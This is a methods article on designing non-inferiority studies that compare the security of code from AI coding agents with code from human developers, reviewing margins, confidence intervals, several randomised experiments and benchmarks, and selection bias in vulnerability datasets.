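# Designing non-inferiority studies that compare coding agent security with human developers

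## What it means to show that an agent is no worse

A non-inferiority study tests whether something new is worse than an existing standard by more than a margin that the researchers fix in advance. The design comes from medicine, where a new drug may have fewer side effects or a simpler dosing schedule than the old one, so doctors can accept it as long as it does not work much worse. An organisation faces a similar question when it lets a coding agent write software that its developers used to write. It usually already has reasons for the change, such as speed or cost, so it only needs to know that the agent will not introduce many more security flaws than the developers would. It has to decide how many more would be too many.

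Egli and Balebako (2026) write in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* that the field lacks a standard method for comparing the security of human and AI-written code, and that existing comparisons contradict each other about which is more secure.

### Agents, assistants and vulnerabilities

A coding agent takes a task, edits files, runs tests and delivers a finished change with little or no human typing. A coding assistant only suggests code, which a human accepts, edits or rejects. Much of the older research on AI and code security concerns assistants. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of five coding agents in live projects, contrasts the suggested snippets in that research with the agent's unit of work, a whole pull request. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a code repository, normally reviewed by someone before it is merged. Results from the two kinds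 of study mean different things, because an assistant study also measures developers' rejection of bad suggestions. Nobody filters an agent's code before review, and it may not be filtered even then.

The study should count vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. A security smell is weaker evidence of harm because it is a code pattern that often indicates a vulnerability but hasn't been confirmed as one. A typical smell is a password written into the source code, which may open a production database or may be a dummy value in a test. Two public lists provide a common vocabulary. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) catalogues types of weakness, such as SQL injection (CWE-89), in which text from a user runs as a database command. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists individual known vulnerabilities in particular products.

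Many researchers look for vulnerabilities with static analysis, which uses software to check code against a set of rules without running it. It is fast and repeatable, but Egli and Balebako point out that it misses context and problems that appear only when the program runs. A warning from such a tool is often closer to a smell, a pattern that suggests a possible weakness, than to a confirmed vulnerability, so researchers have to state whether they are counting smells or confirmed vulnerabilities.

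The study then compares two rates. Let p_A be the share of tasks in which the agent introduces at least one new vulnerability, and p_H the same share for the human comparator. The comparator includes the developers, their tools and their review process.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

Suppose an organisation gives 50 tasks to its developers and 50 similar tasks to an agent. The developers introduce a vulnerability in 5 tasks (10%) and the agent in 8 (16%). A standard test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.37, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the organisation reports "no significant difference". But the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from 7 percentage points lower for the agent to 19 points higher. The agent may be safer than the developers, or it may nearly triple the vulnerability rate. Even if the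 agent's true rate were 20% and the developers' 10%, a study of this size would find no significant difference about seven times in ten.

Now suppose that each side does 10,000 tasks, and vulnerabilities turn up in 1,000 of the developers' tasks and 1,038 of the agent's. The p-value is again about 0.37, and the report would again read "no significant difference". This time the interval runs from −0.5 to 1.2 points, which is good evidence that the agent is not much worse. The p-value cannot distinguish the two cases. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that calculating a p-value assumes there is no difference, so the result cannot be evidence that there is none. Kummervold, Johnsen and colleagues (2012), in *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, point out that removing participants from a study makes a non-significant result more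 likely but does not make the two groups more alike.

Reading a non-significant finding as the absence of an effect is a very common mistake. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 psychology articles that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimate that between 76% and 85% of such articles made this mistake, and that only 4% to 8% openly considered that the study might have missed a real effect. Even researchers who set out to show non-inferiority make it. Kummervold and colleagues reviewed 16 telemedicine studies that claimed to be non-inferiority studies, and found that 7 had only tested for a difference and not found one.

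Some results in code security could be misread in the same way. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, gave 159 freelance and other developers a web programming task with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version, and found no significant difference in security between the groups. They chose 53 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a "medium" effect (f = 0.25), which with three groups means a gap of more than half a standard deviation between the best and worst. The study therefore had a one-in-five chance of missing a medium effect, and a higher chance of missing a smaller one. It was not a test of non-inferiority, and its result is no reason to think that Gemini makes code less secure, but it also doesn't show that code written with Gemini is no worse.

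### The hypotheses and the decision rule

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The researchers first choose a margin, M, the largest increase in the vulnerability rate that the organisation is willing to accept. The hypotheses are then:

- Null hypothesis: p_A − p_H ≥ M. The agent is worse than the comparator by M or more.
- Alternative hypothesis: p_A − p_H < M. The agent is worse by less than M, if it is worse at all.

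The study presumes that the agent is unacceptably worse unless the data show otherwise. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for drug companies, uses the same pair of hypotheses for drugs. The subtraction there is reversed, control minus new drug, because higher values are better when the outcome is a benefit but worse when it is vulnerabilities.

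To apply the test, the researchers calculate the two-sided 95% confidence interval for p_A − p_H and compare its upper limit with M. If the upper limit lies below M, they have shown non-inferiority. With n_A tasks for the agent, n_H separate tasks for the comparator, and hats for the observed rates, the simplest version of the interval is:

(p̂_A − p̂_H) ± 1.96 × √[ p̂_A(1 − p̂_A)/n_A + p̂_H(1 − p̂_H)/n_H ]

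Only the upper limit of the 95% interval determines whether an agent passes, so an agent whose true rate was exactly M above the developers' rate would wrongly pass about 2.5% of the time (one study in 40) rather than 5%. Some researchers instead use a 90% interval, which Kummervold and colleagues recommend. This doubles the risk to one in 20.

The following results and the margin of 3 percentage points are invented. In each case the developers introduce a vulnerability in 10% of tasks.

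| Tasks per group | Agent's rate | Difference in points (95% interval) | Conclusion when M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7% | −3.0 (−4.7 to −1.3) | Non-inferior, and better |
| 300 | 8% | −2.0 (−6.6 to 2.6) | Non-inferior, not shown to be better |
| 2,000 | 10% | 0.0 (−1.9 to 1.9) | Non-inferior |
| 200 | 10% | 0.0 (−5.9 to 5.9) | Non-inferiority not shown |
| 10,000 | 11.5% | 1.5 (0.6 to 2.4) | Non-inferior, and worse |
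| 2,000 | 14% | 4.0 (2.0 to 6.0) | Worse, and non-inferiority not shown |
| 2,000 | 16% | 6.0 (3.9 to 8.1) | Worse by more than the margin |

An agent that exactly matches the developers passes with 2,000 tasks per group and fails with 200. The smaller study has too little data to show whether the agent is inferior, and under this rule an inconclusive result counts as a failure. The agent with a 14% rate is clearly worse than the developers, but the data don't show whether the increase is smaller or larger than 3 points.

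The agent with a rate of 11.5% is measurably worse than the developers, because its whole interval lies above zero. It still passes, because the whole interval also lies below 3. The FDA includes this outcome among the possible results of a non-inferiority trial, and Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to the method, accept that a treatment can be "non-inferior" and "inferior" at once. The two results are compatible because the test only checks whether the increase is smaller than M. But it would be false to call this agent "no worse than humans" in the everyday sense, since over 10,000 tasks it would leave vulnerabilities in about 150 more than the developers would. An organisation that finds this intolerable should choose a smaller margin, and must do so before the study starts.

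The margin has to be set before the study, because almost any result would pass with a margin chosen to fit it. The comparison with 50 tasks per group, whose interval reached 19 points, would pass with a margin of 20. For this reason, the FDA does not accept a finding of non-inferiority when a trial has failed to show superiority and the company chose the margin after seeing the results. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) also strongly discourages setting the margin late, because it is hard for a company to prove that the data did not influence its choice.

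### Careless work helps the agent pass

When a trial finds one treatment better than another, the result itself shows that the trial could detect a difference, but a successful non-inferiority result does not. It could mean that the agent is about as safe as the developers, or that the study would have missed a difference. Assay sensitivity is a study's ability to detect a difference of a given size if one exists.

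The constancy assumption is that the comparator performs in the new study as it did in the earlier studies used to set the margin. Drug trials depend heavily on this assumption because they derive the margin from the past effect of the standard treatment (M1) and the largest acceptable loss of that effect (M2). Biocreep is the decline that builds up when each slightly worse option becomes the comparator for the next. This can happen when an organisation compares its first agent with developers but each later agent only with the one before it.

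Poor conduct reduces a trial's assay sensitivity, and the FDA stresses that this can lead to a false finding of non-inferiority. Loose entry criteria, inadequate measurement, high dropout and errors in delivering the assigned treatment all tend to make two groups look alike. Non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless", as Schumi and Wittes put it, because the investigator wants the groups to look alike, whereas in a superiority trial that similarity makes the trial fail.

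They illustrate this with a randomisation error that leaves each group with half the patients meant for the other. In a coding study, suppose the agent's true rate is 14%, the developers' is 10%, and the margin is again 3 points. A properly run study with 2,000 tasks per group would typically give an interval of about 2 to 6 points for the difference, and the agent would fail. If half the tasks in each group went to the wrong side, both groups would show a rate of about 12%, the interval would run from about −2 to 2 points, and the agent would pass. A larger sample would not correct this error, because it would only narrow the interval around the wrong difference.

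Studies are unlikely to mix the groups that thoroughly, but milder mixing happens. Jost and colleagues had to exclude 7 people from their no-AI group who had used AI tools after being told not to, and they relied on a participant survey to find them. Weak detection also shrinks the measured gap between groups. A scanner that missed half the affected tasks in both groups would make a true gap of 4 points appear as 2.

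The European Medicines Agency notes, however, that if the new treatment is better than the old one, blurring the groups hides part of its advantage, so the error is on the cautious side. Blurring is dangerous when the new treatment is worse. Nobody knows beforehand which is the case, so the agency expects companies to choose statistical methods that suit a worse treatment, unless they can justify otherwise. That seems right for coding agents too, since the study is meant to catch a worse agent.

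### A harm rather than a benefit

The FDA's 2016 guidance, a natural document to borrow from, deals with effectiveness. In its introduction, the FDA says it gives no recommendations on using non-inferiority designs to evaluate a drug's safety. In the trials it has in mind, a placebo would be unethical, so the company compares its drug with one that already works. If the new drug's effect is close enough to the old one's, the new drug must have some effect. The FDA warns that passing such a test does not show that the new drug is as effective as the old one.

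The benefit of a coding agent is working software, and the vulnerabilities it introduces are closer to a side effect. *Lost at C* (2022), an early non-inferiority study of AI-assisted programming, relies on the same analogy. The hypotheses, the decision rule and the warning about careless conduct apply to harms as well as benefits. The usual reasoning behind the margin does not, because it would require the agent to preserve part of a benefit that the developers provide, and their vulnerability rate is not a benefit.

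Regulators have some experience with non-inferiority for harms. The European Medicines Agency's draft lists "non-inferior safety" as a separate objective, meaning that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount, and it bases the margin on a judgement of what increase is acceptable. The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), since withdrawn, set numerical limits. Makers of new diabetes drugs had to compare rates of events such as heart attacks and strokes between patients on the drug and a control group. Before applying for approval, they had to show that the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8. If it was not also below 1.3, they generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was. If developers introduce a vulnerability in 10% of tasks, a limit of 1.3 would mean ruling out an agent rate of 13% or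 more.

However, the FDA did not rely on the upper limit alone. It wrote that a best estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper limit was below 1.8. The agent with the 11.5% rate presents the same problem, since it passes but is measurably worse. A study plan for coding agents could include a similar condition and state, before the first task, what the organisation will do with an agent whose whole interval lies between zero and the margin.

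## Randomised experiments with programmers

If teams choose which tasks to give the agent, they will probably give it routine changes and keep the login system for senior developers. The developers may then introduce more vulnerabilities only because their work is riskier. This comparison confounds differences between the tasks with differences between the workers. Random assignment removes the confounding. When programmers are randomly assigned to work with or without AI, the groups differ at the start only by chance, which the confidence interval accounts for. Several research teams have run controlled experiments on AI assistance and secure coding, and one analysed its results with a non-inferiority test.

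### The first non-inferiority test

For *Lost at C*, Gustavo Sandoval and five colleagues at New York University recruited students from two software courses and an online chat group. They randomly divided the 105 who signed up into two groups, and 58 submitted code, 29 in each group. The students had two weeks to write 11 functions in C for a shopping list stored as a linked list, in which each item holds the memory address of the next. C programmers must manage memory themselves, and a small mistake with an address can let an attacker crash a program or take it over. The assisted group had a coding assistant modelled on GitHub Copilot. Whenever they paused, it suggested a short piece of code from one of OpenAI's Codex models. The control group had no assistant, but both groups could search the web.

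The researchers found automated scanners too unreliable, so three of them read the submissions together, one function at a time, without knowing which group had written them. The review took 22 hours, or 66 person-hours. They gave each weakness a CWE type and called it severe if that type was on a published list of the 25 most dangerous. For each participant, they divided the number of weaknesses by the number of lines of code, then averaged these rates within each group.

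Their margin was relative, so the increase they would tolerate depended on the control group's rate. The null hypothesis was that the assisted group's rate was more than 1.10 times the control group's. At the overall rate they observed, about 150 weaknesses per 1,000 lines, a 10% increase is another 15. They took 10% from medical studies, where it is common, because there was no agreed threshold for code security. That margin may not suit software. They published their data so that others could test other margins, and hoped that the security community would agree on standard values, as medical researchers had.

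The assisted group had fewer weaknesses per line on every version of the measure. For severe weaknesses in functions that compiled, the non-inferiority test gave p = 0.04. For severe weaknesses in functions that also passed the basic tests, the assisted group's average was 22% lower and the test gave p = 0.06. The researchers call both results significant, but report no significant result for weaknesses of all severities combined. Neither p-value meets the threshold of p < 0.025 that corresponds to the usual 95% interval, and only the result for compiling functions would pass with a 90% interval.

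The group with AI assistance had 22% fewer severe weaknesses than the control group, but the sample was small and the students varied too much to show that assistance adds less than 10%. A rough calculation from the published p-value puts the upper limit of the 95% interval at about 20% above the control group. The researchers' conclusion that AI assistance "does not introduce new security risks" is therefore stronger than the data support.

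The result also depends on dividing by lines of code. The assisted students wrote longer programs than the control group, averaging 281 lines against 248. They had slightly more severe weaknesses per compiling function, 2.21 against 2.09, and because they completed more functions, their code contained 451 severe weaknesses in total, against 290. Dividing by lines of code would also favour a coding agent that writes unnecessarily long code.

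In *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval (2026) looks back on the trial and stresses that "no worse than control" does not mean "safe", since both groups wrote many bugs. C is difficult for everyone, and a high error rate in both groups can hide a difference between them. Sandoval also thinks the result could reverse for a web application, where other kinds of flaw dominate.

### Code with no human author

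*Lost at C* also had an "autopilot" arm, the nearest thing to a coding agent in these experiments. The researchers generated 30 complete solutions, ten from each of three Codex models. A script requested one function at a time, checked only that it compiled, and retried if it did not. After ten failures, the script left the function unwritten. The researchers meant this to imitate a user who accepts every suggestion. A modern agent would also run the tests and revise its work.

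Auditing all 30 solutions by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers audited five, all from the model that the assisted students had used. Of the 55 functions in those five solutions, 49 compiled. These averaged 2.02 severe weaknesses each, close to the control group's 2.09. Only 18 functions passed the basic tests, and these averaged 2.39, against 2.14 for the control group. Five solutions are far too few for a non-inferiority test. They also all come from one model working on one assignment, so even many more of them would show little about how the model does on other work.

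### An experiment with the opposite result

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code. They recruited 54 people and analysed 47, after removing those who failed a screening question or quit. Two-thirds were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. Thirty-three people could put questions to a Codex model in a separate window and copy its answers, and the other 14 worked without it. The 2022 version of the paper does not describe how the researchers assigned people to the groups, so it is unclear whether this was strictly a randomised trial.

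Participants had two hours to complete six short tasks in three languages. The researchers later discarded one task because its wording was too vague.

| Task | Secure answers with assistant | Secure answers without | p-value for the assistant's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 0.046 |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0.16 |
| Open files only from a permitted folder (Python) | 9% | 29% | 0.39 |
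| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 39% | 64% | 0.07 |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 21% | 0.85 |

The p-values come from a model that adjusts for programming experience, security classes and student status. On some tasks the model counts partly secure answers as secure, so the p-values do not correspond exactly to the percentages beside them. For encryption, the assisted group's odds of a secure answer were about a fifth of the control group's, but the 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.97 times the control group's odds. The assistant may therefore have greatly reduced security or made almost no difference. The control group had 14 people, so one person's answer changes its percentage by 7 points.

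The assistant also made people overconfident. Among participants whose answers were insecure, those with the assistant rated the security of their answers higher than the control group did on all five tasks. For encryption, the average ratings were 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it, on a five-point scale. A study that asked developers whether their code was secure would therefore be biased towards the assistant. Within the assisted group, people who wrote secure answers trusted the assistant less than those who did not.

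### Why the results differ

The two experiments roughly agree on C, because Perry and colleagues found no clear effect on their only C task. The large gaps between their groups were in Python and JavaScript, on tasks where one choice can decide whether the whole answer is secure. On the database task, Codex tended to build the command by joining pieces of text, which allows SQL injection. This flaw appeared in 36% of the assisted group's answers and 7% of the control group's. The linked list task required dozens of small checks, such as whether a pointer was null, and both groups often left them out.

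Different scoring methods widen the gap between the two studies' results. Perry and colleagues counted an answer as insecure for one bad choice of encryption library, whereas in *Lost at C* one more flaw in a 250-line program barely changed the rate. The students in *Lost at C* also had two weeks and an autocomplete tool, which gave them more time to notice a bad suggestion than Perry's participants, who had two hours and could copy a whole function from another window. Differences between the participants probably explain less, since both samples were mainly students.

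Chance may also have contributed, because both samples were small. In another experiment, Asare and colleagues gave 25 students and professionals two tasks in C. According to Jost and colleagues' summary, participants with Copilot wrote more secure code on the harder task and did about as well on the easier one as those without it.

All the Codex results come from models that were current in 2022 and could do little more than complete a function, so the vulnerability rates they report are no guide to today's agents. The experiments are still useful as examples of how to design a study and what can go wrong with it.

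### Newer tools and professional developers

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) studied 44 professional freelance developers in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. Each developer did one Java task with GitHub Copilot and another without any AI, and the researchers randomised both the order of the tasks and which one came with Copilot. Because every developer worked in both conditions, which is called a crossover design, a few unusually good developers could not all end up on one side. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to obtain a user's permission to read a Gmail inbox. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

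On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers got working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it. Two reviewers checked every submission by hand and found that none was fully secure in either condition. Mousavi and colleagues take the equal rates as a sign that Copilot added no further risk in their setting.

These results would be misleading in a non-inferiority study whose endpoint was the share of tasks with at least one vulnerability. Both rates are 100%, so the difference is zero and the simple formula for the confidence interval gives a range from 0 to 0. The AI would pass with any margin, however small, because its rate could not be higher than the 100% seen without it. The study therefore has no assay sensitivity on that endpoint. A difference was slightly easier to detect for individual mistakes, which not every developer made. In the connection task, 19 of 22 developers without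 Copilot and 18 of 22 with it allowed outdated encryption. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 26 points lower with Copilot to 17 points higher, which is too wide to support any sensible margin.

The researchers also went back to the saved sessions and asked Copilot to review the code against security best practices. It then corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated encryption, but fixed much less on the Gmail task. An agent's vulnerability rate can evidently depend on a single line of instructions, so a study has to specify both the instructions and the model in advance.

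The Gemini experiment by Jost and colleagues found no significant difference in security, but its estimates favoured the groups using AI. They checked each working submission for five kinds of vulnerability. Submissions passed an average of 1.81 checks without AI, 2.07 with the free version of Gemini and 2.26 with the paid one. The odds of passing a check were 1.31 times as high with the free version as without AI (95% interval 0.88 to 1.93), and 1.54 times as high with the paid version (1.06 to 2.25). The paid version's advantage was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.065).

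The intervals around these figures make a large harm from Gemini unlikely on this task. The researchers might well have shown non-inferiority if they had fixed a margin beforehand. The gain came mostly from password storage, which 40% of the group without AI got wrong, compared with 17% and 20% of the groups with Gemini. Between 93% and 96% of every group failed the check for cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website sends commands through a logged-in user's browser, so that check could hardly have detected harm from an assistant.

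Other recent work adds little so far. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) is about repairing vulnerabilities rather than introducing them. In its pilot with eight PhD students, 8 of 16 submissions made with a language model passed the security tests, compared with 7 of 16 made by hand. *The Vibe Shift in Software Engineering* (2026) favours traditional coding, with 10% more vulnerabilities under Copilot and 22% more under simulated "vibe coding", where the programmer describes the program in conversation and the AI writes it. However, its results table describes the number found in traditional coding only as "minimal", so the 22% increase could be very small.

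### Assisted people are not agents

Except for the small autopilot arm, these experiments compare people who have AI help with people who don't. *Lost at C* traced where each flaw in the assisted students' code came from. The students wrote 60% of the lines themselves and introduced 63% of the flaws. About a third of the lines came from Codex, word for word or with edits.

The lines students wrote themselves dilute any harm from the AI. If those lines were exactly as secure as before, the suggested lines could contain about 30% more weaknesses per line and the whole program would still be only 10% worse. An agent writes all the code, so its programs would be the full 30% worse. A careless user can also make an assistant look less secure than it is, by asking for the wrong thing or pasting a good suggestion in the wrong place. So non-inferiority for an assistant does not carry over to an agent,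 even one built on the same model.

An organisation needs an experiment that randomly assigns tasks to either an agent or the organisation's developers. Egli and Balebako have built software for a similar experiment. It gives people and models the same written exercise, runs their code in identical environments and records every setting. They tried it on 13 Python exercises, using a curated set of human code rather than newly recruited developers. They warn that the same model can produce different code each time, so researchers need to work out how many runs to do, just as they work out how many human participants to include.

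### Tasks and people that go missing

Randomisation makes the groups comparable at assignment, but they stay comparable only if the researchers can analyse nearly everyone. *Lost at C* lost 47 of its 105 volunteers, leaving 29 in each group. The people who left one group may still have differed from those who left the other. For example, weaker programmers may have been more likely to give up without an assistant, which would have made the control group look better than it should.

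Jost and colleagues assigned 189 people and then excluded 30 for breaking the rules on AI use. They also gave no security score to people whose code did not work. This left scores for 78% of those assigned to work without AI, 61% of those assigned to the free version and 81% of those assigned to the paid version. The people missing from the free-version group could easily have changed its average security score.

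Recruiting people to work without AI is also getting harder. The best evidence comes from experiments on speed, not security, by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Because the developers defined the tasks first, they could not adjust them to suit the tool. METR (2026) then ran a larger version with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but concluded that the result was unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without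 AI. Some did not finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of them.

A security experiment with a group that works without AI would face the same refusals to take part. The developers who still agree to join may be unusual in ways that affect security, and the tasks they hold back may be the large, complicated ones where an agent could do the most damage. Higher pay and fixed tasks, both of which METR is considering, would help. Letting developers use their normal tools, including AI, would help more, but the agent would then be compared with developers who can use AI.

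With agents, the missing data will often be tasks that the agent failed to complete. Suppose an organisation randomly assigns 100 tasks to its agent and 100 to its developers. Each group has 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and both the agent and the developers have a 5% chance of introducing a vulnerability in an easy task and a 40% chance in a hard one. The developers finish everything and introduce vulnerabilities in about 12 tasks, or 12%. The agent finishes only the easy tasks and introduces vulnerabilities in about 4 of 80, or 5%. It looks 7 percentage points safer than the developers, although it is no safer on either kind of task. Egli and Balebako's software would not prevent this bias, because it passes only working code to the security analysis.

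Counting the unfinished tasks as free of vulnerabilities would distort the comparison further, since the agent's rate would fall to 4%. It is better for developers to finish the tasks the agent cannot, as they would in practice, and for the researchers to count those tasks in the agent's group. In the example, this brings the group's rate back to 12%. The study then compares having the agent try each task first with having developers do all the work, and every task stays in the group it was randomly assigned to.

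## Tests built from code that humans have already written

Experiments with programmers are slow and expensive, and people willing to work without AI are getting harder to find. Many researchers therefore skip recruitment and give a model a set of tasks, then check its code. If they want a human comparison, they use code that people wrote years earlier for other reasons. This method is cheap and can cover hundreds or thousands of tasks. Its weakness is the human comparison, which is often missing or selected in a way that partly determines the result in advance.

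### Failure rates with no human comparison

The often-quoted early figure that about 40% of AI-written programs are vulnerable comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021). The researchers wrote 89 short unfinished programs and asked GitHub Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. They designed each program so that a naive but working completion could contain one particular weakness. They checked each of the 1,689 results only for the weakness its program was designed to test, and did not check whether the code worked.

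Nobody completed the same 89 programs by hand, so we don't know whether Copilot was safer than developers. Its 40% rate of weaknesses would be lower than theirs if they would have left the weakness in 60% of the programs, but four times as high if they would have left it in 10%. A rate of 40% may not be unusually high for people, since only 43% of those working without AI in the experiment by Perry and colleagues gave a secure answer to the encryption task.

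A human rate from another source doesn't solve the problem, because the rate depends on the tasks and the unit of counting. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, mention an industry report that found at least one vulnerability in 81% of 2,049 codebases. A codebase can run to millions of lines, so the 81% figure can't be compared directly with Copilot's 40%.

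Tests of current agents also lack a comparison with human developers. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, wrote specifications for 100 web applications. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex CLI, running GPT-5.5, each built every application twice, once from a plain request and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. Scanners reported 6,721 findings in the 400 applications, or about 17 each. Andročec warns that this number can't be interpreted on its own, because scanners raise false alarms and miss real flaws. The two prompts can still be compared, since the same scanners checked both sets of applications. The security paragraph cut the findings per application by about a third (ratio 0.65, 95% interval 0.60 to 0.71). The same scanners could have compared the agents with developers if developers had built the same 100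 applications.

### Tasks chosen because a developer failed

Asare and colleagues compared Copilot with human developers by having it write code at places where developers had made a security mistake. They used a public collection of C and C++ vulnerabilities, each linked to the change that fixed it, and selected the 153 most recent cases where the fix changed one continuous block of one file. For each case, they deleted the vulnerable lines and everything after them, placed the cursor where the deleted code had begun, and accepted Copilot's top suggestion.

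Copilot reproduced the original vulnerability in 51 cases (33%) and the developers' later fix in 39 cases (25%). The other 63 suggestions (41%) matched neither version closely enough to classify. The researchers concluded that Copilot is "not as bad as human developers" at introducing vulnerabilities.

The result is in doubt partly because nobody tested whether the 63 unclassified suggestions were safe. If all of them contained the original flaw, Copilot's rate of reproducing it would be 75%. The researchers also did not look for new vulnerabilities that Copilot might have added.

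A bigger problem is that the researchers only used cases in which the developers had failed. The human failure rate was therefore 100% across the 153 cases, and Copilot's could not exceed it. The Gmail task in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment had the same defect.

### What happens when only the failures are kept

Suppose there are 1,000 equally risky tasks, and a developer has a 5% chance of introducing a vulnerability in each. Developers do all of them and introduce vulnerabilities in 50. A researcher then gives only those 50 tasks to an agent.

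On these tasks the developers' failure rate is 100% by construction. But the tasks are not unusual, and the developers who failed them were unlucky. Equally skilled developers who were new to the tasks would fail about 2.5 of the 50, or 5%. An agent that fails 33% of them therefore looks three times safer than the developers, when its failure rate is actually over six times theirs.

Real tasks are not equally risky. At the opposite extreme, every developer would fail the same 50 of the 1,000 tasks, and nobody would fail the other 950. A new developer would then fail all 50 too, and if an agent failed only 33% of them, its result would reflect a real advantage over developers on those tasks.

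Most real collections of tasks must lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose developers have a 1% chance of failing each of 900 easy tasks and a 41% chance of failing each of 100 hard ones. They would again fail about 50 tasks, 9 easy and 41 hard. Another developer who attempted those 50 would fail about 17 of them, or 34%.

| Developers' risk across the 1,000 tasks | Fresh developer's failure rate on the 50 kept tasks | An agent that fails 33% of the 50 is |
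|---|---|---|
| 5% on every task | 5% | Over six times worse |
| 1% on 900 tasks, 41% on 100 | 34% | About the same |
| 0% on 950 tasks, 100% on 50 | 100% | Three times better |

There is a general formula. A task on which developers have a risk r of failing also has a chance r of ending up among the kept tasks, so riskier tasks are over-represented in proportion to their risk. If m is the average risk over all the tasks and v is the variance of the risk, a fresh developer's expected failure rate on the kept tasks is:

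m + v/m

When all tasks are equally risky, v is zero and the fresh developer fails at the ordinary rate, m. The more the tasks differ in risk, the closer the fresh developer's failure rate gets to 100%. We cannot estimate v from Asare and colleagues' data, because each task had only one human attempt. Their 33% is therefore consistent with Copilot being much worse than developers, about as good, or better.

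The test also misses any vulnerabilities that an agent introduces in the discarded tasks. For example, an agent might avoid all 50 of the developers' mistakes but introduce vulnerabilities in 95 of the other 950 tasks. It would get a perfect score on the test despite leaving nearly twice as many vulnerabilities as the developers.

### Two benchmarks for agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. Two recent benchmarks also reuse human mistakes, but they test agents, which have to edit whole repositories rather than fill a gap in one file.

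Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) built *SecureVibeBench* from 4,993 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. They traced each vulnerability to the change that introduced it, then checked that a program designed to trigger the flaw did so after that change but not just before it. These and other checks left 105 tasks. In each, an agent receives the project as it stood before that change and a description of the feature the developer was adding. The best agent, SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote working, secure code in 23.8% of tasks. Its code did not work in 53.3% of tasks, so about half of its working solutions passed the security checks.

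*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the other benchmark, SusVibes. In each of its 186 tasks, an agent rebuilds a feature of a Python project that a developer had once written insecurely. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code in 57% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure in only 11.8% of tasks.

Newer agents have improved much more at writing working code than at writing secure code. In *Agent Security League*, a report from the security company Endor Labs, Compagna (2026) tested 13 combinations of agent and model on an earlier version of SusVibes with 200 tasks. As of May 2026, Codex with GPT-5.4 had the best secure score, 17.3%. Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 produced working code in 84.4% of tasks, but the code was also secure in only 7.8% of tasks.

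Scores like these don't show whether agents are less secure than developers, because the rules for choosing tasks fix the human scores. A task qualifies only if the developers' original code had the vulnerability, so that code would score 0% on both benchmarks, and any agent scoring above zero would beat it. SusVibes also requires the developers' repaired version to pass all the tests, so the repaired code scores 100%. Neither human score estimates p_H, the rate at which developers would fail if they attempted the tasks today.

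Chen and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks could not fairly compare humans and agents because they did not recreate the situation in which the human made the mistake. SusVibes, for example, starts from the version just before the fix, when the flaw may have been in the project for years. Recreating the original situation removes a real difference between the agent's task and the developer's, but it does not address selection, because a developer failed in all 105 situations.

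One small comparison in their paper is less exposed to this problem. They used a scanner to look for flaws other than the one they had chosen each task for. In 4.9% of cases, the agent's code worked and avoided the original vulnerability but triggered a new warning. This fell to 2.6% when they ignored warnings that the human version also triggered. But this method leaves out warnings that only the human version triggered, so it cannot give a human rate to compare with the agents'. When the researchers examined 120 flagged programs by hand, about half were not vulnerable.

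### Published code may already have been repaired

Another approach is to collect ordinary human functions, with no requirement that they contain a mistake, and have a model write its own version of each. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, did this with 507,044 Python and Java functions from public GitHub projects. They gave three models the first line of each function, which names it and its inputs, and the developers' description of what it does. In a larger study, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, added 280,518 functions in C. Both studies used the same security scanner. The share of functions with at least one warning was:

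| Language | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

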